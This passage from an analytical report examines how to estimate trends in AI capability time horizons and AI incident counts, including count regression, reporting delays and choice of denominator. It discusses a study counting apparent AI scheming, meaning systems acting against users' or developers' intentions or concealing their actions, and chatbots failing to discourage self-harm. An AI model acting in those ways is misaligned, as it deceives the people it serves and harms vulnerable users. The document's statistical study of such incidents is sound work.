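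METR found a larger speed-up at Anthropic, 1.9-fold, using Anthropic's own version of the index and including models that the company has not released. The public models alone could still fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in the rate, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the internal models rule out that reading. Globaia notes that METR's ratio is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. Epoch AI's public index could therefore stay close to its line for some time after progress inside a company has sped up.

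### How far time horizons can still be checked

Extending METR's three doubling times of January 2026 from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to 3 September 2026 gives these forecasts for GPT-6 Astra:

| Start of the fit | Doubling time (days) | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 14 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 24 |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 49 |

Only the slowest forecast is below the 16-hour limit of METR's old task suite. That suite could have shown that the horizon was longer, but not whether it was closer to 24 or 49 hours.

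Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new suite. This is closest to the forecast from the fit since 2024. But changing the suite can change a horizon substantially, and METR's previous change raised GPT-5's by 55%. If the new suite raised GPT-6 Astra's horizon by the same percentage, its horizon on the old suite would be about 26 hours, close to the forecast from the fit since 2023.

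The new suite's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between those two fits, but it is a new estimate of the trend, not a test of the old ones. Testing them would require measuring Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks and comparing the ratio of their horizons with the ratio each fit predicts, which is 4.5 for the fit since 2023 and 9.2 for the fit since 2024. The result could favour one fit only if both horizons were accurate to well within a factor of two.

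## Trend estimates for AI incident counts

Incident counts behave differently from benchmark scores. They are whole numbers, and counts for short periods are often tied or zero. Their random variation grows with their size. If incidents are independent, a count that averages 10 a year will vary by about 3 from year to year, and one that averages 1,000 will vary by about 32. The totals also depend on late reports and on collectors' methods, which change over time.

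### How the databases count

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles they happen to read, and on editors who decide what is a separate incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Just 123 named contributors had made 84% of its 5,866 submissions. If a few of these people became busier or lost interest, the yearly total could change noticeably even if the number of real incidents did not.

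The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models sort groups of related articles from a news service into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes articles in a moving four-day window, so an event that returns to the news months later, for example because of a lawsuit, can appear as a new incident.

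Duplicates can greatly inflate a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Entries also differ enormously in how much harm they describe. The same search of the AI Incident Database found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The language model's estimates from these entries were 2 instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the 2025 entries, each covering a large class of cases, account for almost all of the increase.

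An incident reaches either database only if someone detects it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as within scope. If half of the remaining cases pass each of these six steps, 1.6% end up in the database. If 60% pass each step, 4.7% do, and the count triples with no increase in harm.

California offers a rare check on news-based counts, because companies testing autonomous vehicles there must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. The monthly correlation was only 0.12, or at most 0.20 when allowing for a delay of up to six months. A search for breakpoints found three in the database and five in the collision reports, of which two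 coincided. The database never had more than four such incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The database is therefore a poor guide to month-to-month changes in collisions, although counts this small would correlate weakly even if journalists picked collisions at random.

### Rank methods on yearly and monthly counts

The AI Index totals for 2023 to 2025 (149, 233 and 362) give three pairwise slopes, shown here raw and after taking natural logarithms:

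| Years | Raw slope (incidents a year) | Slope of the logarithm | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 84 | 0.447 | 56% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 129 | 0.441 | 55% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 106.5 | 0.444 | 56% |

The Mann–Kendall p-value is 0.33, as it is for any three rising values. The Theil–Sen slope is 106.5 incidents a year on the raw scale. On the logarithmic scale, it corresponds to growth of 56% a year, or a doubling time of about 19 months.

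With three evenly spaced points, the slope from the first to the last is the average of the other two pairwise slopes, so it is always the median of the three. It is also the least-squares slope. The Theil–Sen method therefore gives no protection here against an error in the total for 2023 or 2025, which directly changes the estimate.

Monthly counts provide more points but also many ties. Abraham and colleagues' data covered 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents over 128 months, and 73 of those months had no incidents. If one year has two months with a single incident each and the next year has six, the number of incidents triples, but 148 of the 276 pairs of months are tied. More than half of the pairwise slopes are then zero, so their median, the Theil–Sen slope, is also zero.

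Taking logarithms of monthly counts also fails when a month has no incidents, because zero has no logarithm. Analysts sometimes add 1 to every count first, but this makes a rise from 0 to 1 look as large as a rise from 9 to 19.

### Poisson and negative binomial regression

Count regression avoids both problems by taking the logarithm of the expected count instead of the observed one:

$$\ln \mu_t = a + bt + \ln E_t.$$

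Here $\mu_t$ is the expected count in period $t$, $e^b$ is the growth factor per period, and $E_t$ is the exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held. If the model includes $E_t$, $b$ measures growth in incidents per unit of exposure rather than growth in the count itself.

Poisson regression assumes that incidents occur independently at the expected rate, which makes the variance of each count equal to its mean. For the three yearly totals, it estimates growth of 56% a year, with a 95% interval from 42% to 71% and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. The Mann–Kendall p-value is much larger because that test uses only the order of the three totals, while Poisson regression treats them as counts of 744 independent incidents.

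Incidents are often not independent. One new product can cause a series of similar failures, and one shocking case can send journalists looking for others. The result is overdispersion, which means that counts vary more than a Poisson process allows. Negative binomial regression adds a parameter $\alpha$ for this extra variation:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_t) = \mu_t + \alpha\mu_t^2.$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, this is the Poisson model. Overdispersion makes the Poisson model's reported interval too narrow, but it does not bias the estimate of the growth rate if the formula for the expected count is right.

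Abraham and colleagues found variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their data on autonomous vehicles and deepfakes, so they used the negative binomial model. For autonomous vehicles, this ratio more likely describes the 565 news reports, which come in bursts after a serious crash. It cannot describe the 75 separate incidents, because with 73 empty months the variance of their monthly counts could be at most about six times the mean, even if 21 had occurred in one month. Counting incidents instead of reports removes much of the overdispersion before any model is fitted.

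The table shows how different amounts of overdispersion would affect the estimates from the yearly totals. The ratio of 1.8 comes from daily counts in a 2026 study of social-media posts.

| Variance divided by mean | 95% interval for yearly growth | 95% prediction interval for the 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 42% to 71% | 466 to 684 |
| 1.8 | 38% to 76% | 436 to 731 |
| 13 | 12% to 117% | 282 to 1,129 |

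Three totals are too few to determine which row is right. They lie so close to the fitted curve that even a Poisson process would produce a fit this good only about 3% of the time, so the closeness is probably luck. An analyst needs monthly or quarterly counts to estimate the overdispersion.

Poisson regression is better when the counts' variance around the fitted trend is close to their mean, or when there are too few counts to estimate $\alpha$. If there are too few, the analyst should also publish wider intervals, as in the table. Negative binomial regression suits longer series with clear bursts, and it gives busy periods less influence. A month with an expected count of 20 has ten times the weight of a month with an expected count of 2 in a Poisson fit, but only 1.3 times the weight in a negative binomial fit with $\alpha = 1.5$, the value Abraham and colleagues used for deepfakes. Neither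 model corrects for serial correlation.

### Late reports

Counts for the most recent periods are usually incomplete because some incidents are reported late. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. They fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a normal curve. The fitted distribution has a very long tail. It implies a median delay of only 17 days, with 59% of incidents reported within 30 days, 74% within 90 days and 88% within a year.

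Suppose these delays applied to a whole database and incidents were spread evenly over time. On 31 December, the database would contain about 77% of that year's incidents and 91% of the previous year's. A flat series would then appear to have fallen by 15%.

The correction, known as nowcasting, divides each recent count by the share of incidents expected to have been reported by then. If that share is 59% after 30 days, a month with 6 incidents on file 30 days later has an estimated total of 6 / 0.59, or about 10. The division also magnifies noise, since one extra or missing incident changes the estimate by 1.7. The correction is reliable only if delays stay the same. Since 2021, the median delay for deepfake incidents has been one day, so a correction based on older cases would overstate recent counts. An analyst also has to allow for the slowest reports, which are still missing from the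 data used to estimate the delays.

A simpler method is to compare totals published equally long after the years they cover. The totals of 149 for 2023 and 233 for 2024 come from the same edition of the AI Index, so the database had an extra year to collect reports about 2023, and the 56% growth between them is probably too low. The totals of 233 and 362 are easier to compare because each appeared in the year after the incidents. The nearly identical growth rates in the two years may therefore be partly a coincidence.

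### Forecasts from counts

A forecaster with only the totals for 2023 and 2024 could have multiplied the 2024 total of 233 by the growth factor of 1.56 and predicted 364 incidents for 2025. The AI Index reported 362. But a Poisson model would have given a 95% prediction interval from 265 to 502, so coming within two incidents was largely luck. A convincing backtest would use expanding-window validation on the totals as they stood at each cutoff, before late reports were added.

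The choice of model also limits which trends can be forecast. A regression with a constant growth rate always predicts more growth. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues instead used a weighted average of recent values as the forecast, because incidents had risen after well-known crashes and then fallen back. This method cannot predict the next burst, and they warn that its intervals may be too narrow in volatile periods.

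The central estimate behind the table above, 564 incidents for 2026, is a forecast of what the database will contain if its contributors and editors keep working in the same way. Neither type of forecast predicts how much harm AI will do.

### A fivefold rise in five months

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

$$N = E \times h \times q,$$

where $E$ is the amount of use, $h$ the number of incidents per unit of use and $q$ the share of incidents that people report. A significant rise in $N$ could come from any of them. Two studies from 2026 tried to separate the three and reached results that point in opposite directions.

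Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, counted cases in which an AI system appeared to act against its user's or developer's intentions or to conceal what it was doing. They collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X that contained images or shared chats and were dated 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. One language model kept 183,420 posts that might be relevant, and a stronger one scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more.

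They compared the first and last 32 days:

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Related posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.72-fold |
| Incidents per related post | 0.21% | 0.60% | 2.9-fold |

The last increase is reported as 2.94-fold, but the totals in the table give a ratio of 2.86. The reported figure is probably an average of the daily ratios.

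To test whether such differences could be due to chance, they used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by order alone, much as the Mann–Kendall test does for a single series. It pairs every day in the first group with every day in the last, giving 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and counts the pairs in which the later day has the higher value, with ties counting as half. This count, $U$, was 1,017 for the daily incidents, so the later day was higher in 99% of pairs.

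If all 64 days were independent draws from one distribution, $U$ would average 512, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{32 \times 32 \times 65}{12}} \approx 74.$$

The observed value is almost seven standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of about 5 in a trillion. For incidents per related post, the p-value is 8 in ten billion, or about six standard deviations. The later day has the higher ratio in roughly 95% of pairs of days.

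These p-values assume independent days, but a widely shared post can prompt others for days. If a fraction $\rho$ of each day's deviation from the average carries over to the next day, the variance of $U$ grows by a factor of roughly $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is 3, and the result for incidents per post is still 3.5 standard deviations from chance. It would become insignificant at the 5% level only if $\rho$ were at least about 0.8. Ordinary short-lived correlation is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two months.

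Slower changes are a more serious problem. If the level of reporting drifts from month to month, 64 days provide little more information than two observations, one for each month. The test can show that the months differed, but not that the difference is part of a lasting trend.

The comparison also leaves out the 88 days in between, which contain 45% of the incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a Poisson regression to all 152 days and found growth of about 47% a month. With steady growth at that rate, about 365 incidents would have fallen in the middle 88 days and 275 in the last 32. The actual counts were 314 and 319, so the increase came later and more suddenly than it would have under steady growth. Several widely used coding models came out in February 2026, but five months of data cannot show whether their release started a lasting rise or a temporary burst.

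When the regression also included the daily numbers of related posts and of negative posts about AI, the growth rate fell to about 27% a month, with a p-value below one in a billion. A negative binomial refit, run because the variance was 1.8 times the mean, raised the p-value to 0.006. That is a much larger increase than the overdispersion explains, since widening the standard error by the square root of 1.8 would have given a p-value of about 4 in a million. Either the estimated growth rate also changed or the refit allowed for more scatter than the data contain. The trend remains significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than the Poisson p-value suggests.

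A larger uncertainty is whether people changed what they shared. Dividing by related posts corrects for a general increase in discussion, but not for a change in the quality of the evidence. An incident needed a clear screenshot or transcript to score 5, so the ratio would rise if users began attaching better screenshots, even if AI systems behaved as before.

The same model scored every post, so the scoring stayed constant. On 52 test posts, its agreement with human experts was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. The 0.77 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of nine models on those same posts. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so a small change in the typical post could move many across the threshold. Repeating the comparison with only the 182 incidents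 that scored 6 or more would show how much the result depends on borderline cases.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of AI agents, changes in reporting and changes in how the systems behave could all explain the rise. Their data give good evidence that reports of this kind became more common on X, in total and relative to related posts. Because the data do not include how much people used the systems, they cannot show whether incidents per use increased.

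### An 80% fall per unit of use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. The incident index combines four series: generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's safety reports, and Anthropic's safety reports. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. They divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results within each index, giving business spending double weight.

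To check whether one source was responsible for the outcome, they recalculated the indices with each series left out in turn:

| 2025 value, with 2023 = 1 | All series | Range with one series left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77 | 2.54 to 5.94 |
| Usage index | 19.26 | 15.13 to 33.58 |
| Incidents per unit of use | 0.196 | 0.112 to 0.309 |

Incidents per unit of use fell by 80%, and by 69% to 89% when any one series was left out. They also fell in 35 of the 36 cases where two series were left out. In the exception, which omitted the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, the incident index jumped to 145.8 because the remaining company data were largely missing for 2023.

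Missing data affect the other results too. If four positive series average 3.77, removing one can raise the average to 5.03 at most, but the reported range reaches 5.94. Leaving out one series must therefore also change how the incomplete ones are included in the index. The simple comparisons are easier to interpret. Between 2023 and 2025, generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled, while business spending on models grew 25-fold.

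The leave-one-out ranges are not confidence intervals, and they do not reveal a bias that all the sources share. For example, people may report a smaller share of incidents as AI failures become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect this is happening in the AI Incident Database. The reported share would need to have dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level to account for the whole 80% fall. Company reports have the opposite problem, since better detection raises the number of violations a company finds, and many of these are harms it prevented.

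Trout and colleagues call their analysis descriptive because three yearly values are too few for a formal test. The direction of the result is plausible, but the 80% figure depends heavily on which measures of use go into the index.

### How the denominator changes the answer

The result changes a great deal with the pair of series:

| Incidents counted | Growth | Denominator | Growth | Incidents per unit |
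|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent scheming on X, October 2025 to March 2026 | 4.9-fold | Related posts | 1.72-fold | Up 2.9-fold |
| Generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database, 2023 to 2025 | 2.2-fold | Business spending on models | 25-fold | Down 91% |
| OpenAI moderation reports and actions, 2024 to 2025 | 5.1-fold | ChatGPT messages | 5.8-fold | Down 12.5% |

The ratio for OpenAI covers only one company, and it fell far less than the ratio based on business spending. Business spending is an awkward denominator because most of the incidents involve consumers. The amount of text that models process is not a simple substitute, because reasoning models generate much more text for the same task.

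Changing the denominator can reverse the sign of a trend, even when the incidents are the same. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave inadequate responses in 2.4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and in 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations on these topics rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate per conversation fell by 44%, from 60% to 33%. The US population hardly changed, so the rate per resident rose by about two-thirds. Someone asking whether chatbots have become safer to talk to needs the rate per conversation, while a health service planning for the consequences needs the rate per resident.

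The estimated fall in harm per conversation also rests on indirect evidence. The researchers took failure rates from OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations and applied them to all chatbots, so the estimate reflects those test results more than any observed decline in harm. After allowing for rough uncertainty factors of 1.5 to 2 in their estimates, they put the probability that use rose while harm per use fell at only 59%.

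Dividing incident counts by exposure sometimes makes little difference to what the data can establish. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of autonomous vehicle incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. They attribute the flat count to more driving at a lower risk per mile. But the fall in the rate had a p-value of 0.27, so the data are also compatible with no change.

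A denominator can also change when an increase appears to begin. Deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database surged in 2023. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the counts for public interest, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of deepfake software. They measured availability by the stars users had given eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. On this measure, the lasting increase began in March 2022. Stars mainly reflect interest among programmers, so the earlier date depends on the assumption that this interest tracks the number of people making deepfakes.

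When no good measure of use exists, an analyst can calculate how fast use would have to grow to account for the rise in incidents. For the incidents on X, use would have to grow 4.9-fold in about four months, assuming the share of incidents that were reported stayed the same. The usage index of Trout and colleagues grew 19-fold in two years, or about 1.6-fold in four months. General growth in AI use would not have been enough, but the use of agents that can run commands and edit files may have grown much faster. Settling the question would require monthly counts of the tasks people gave to such agents.
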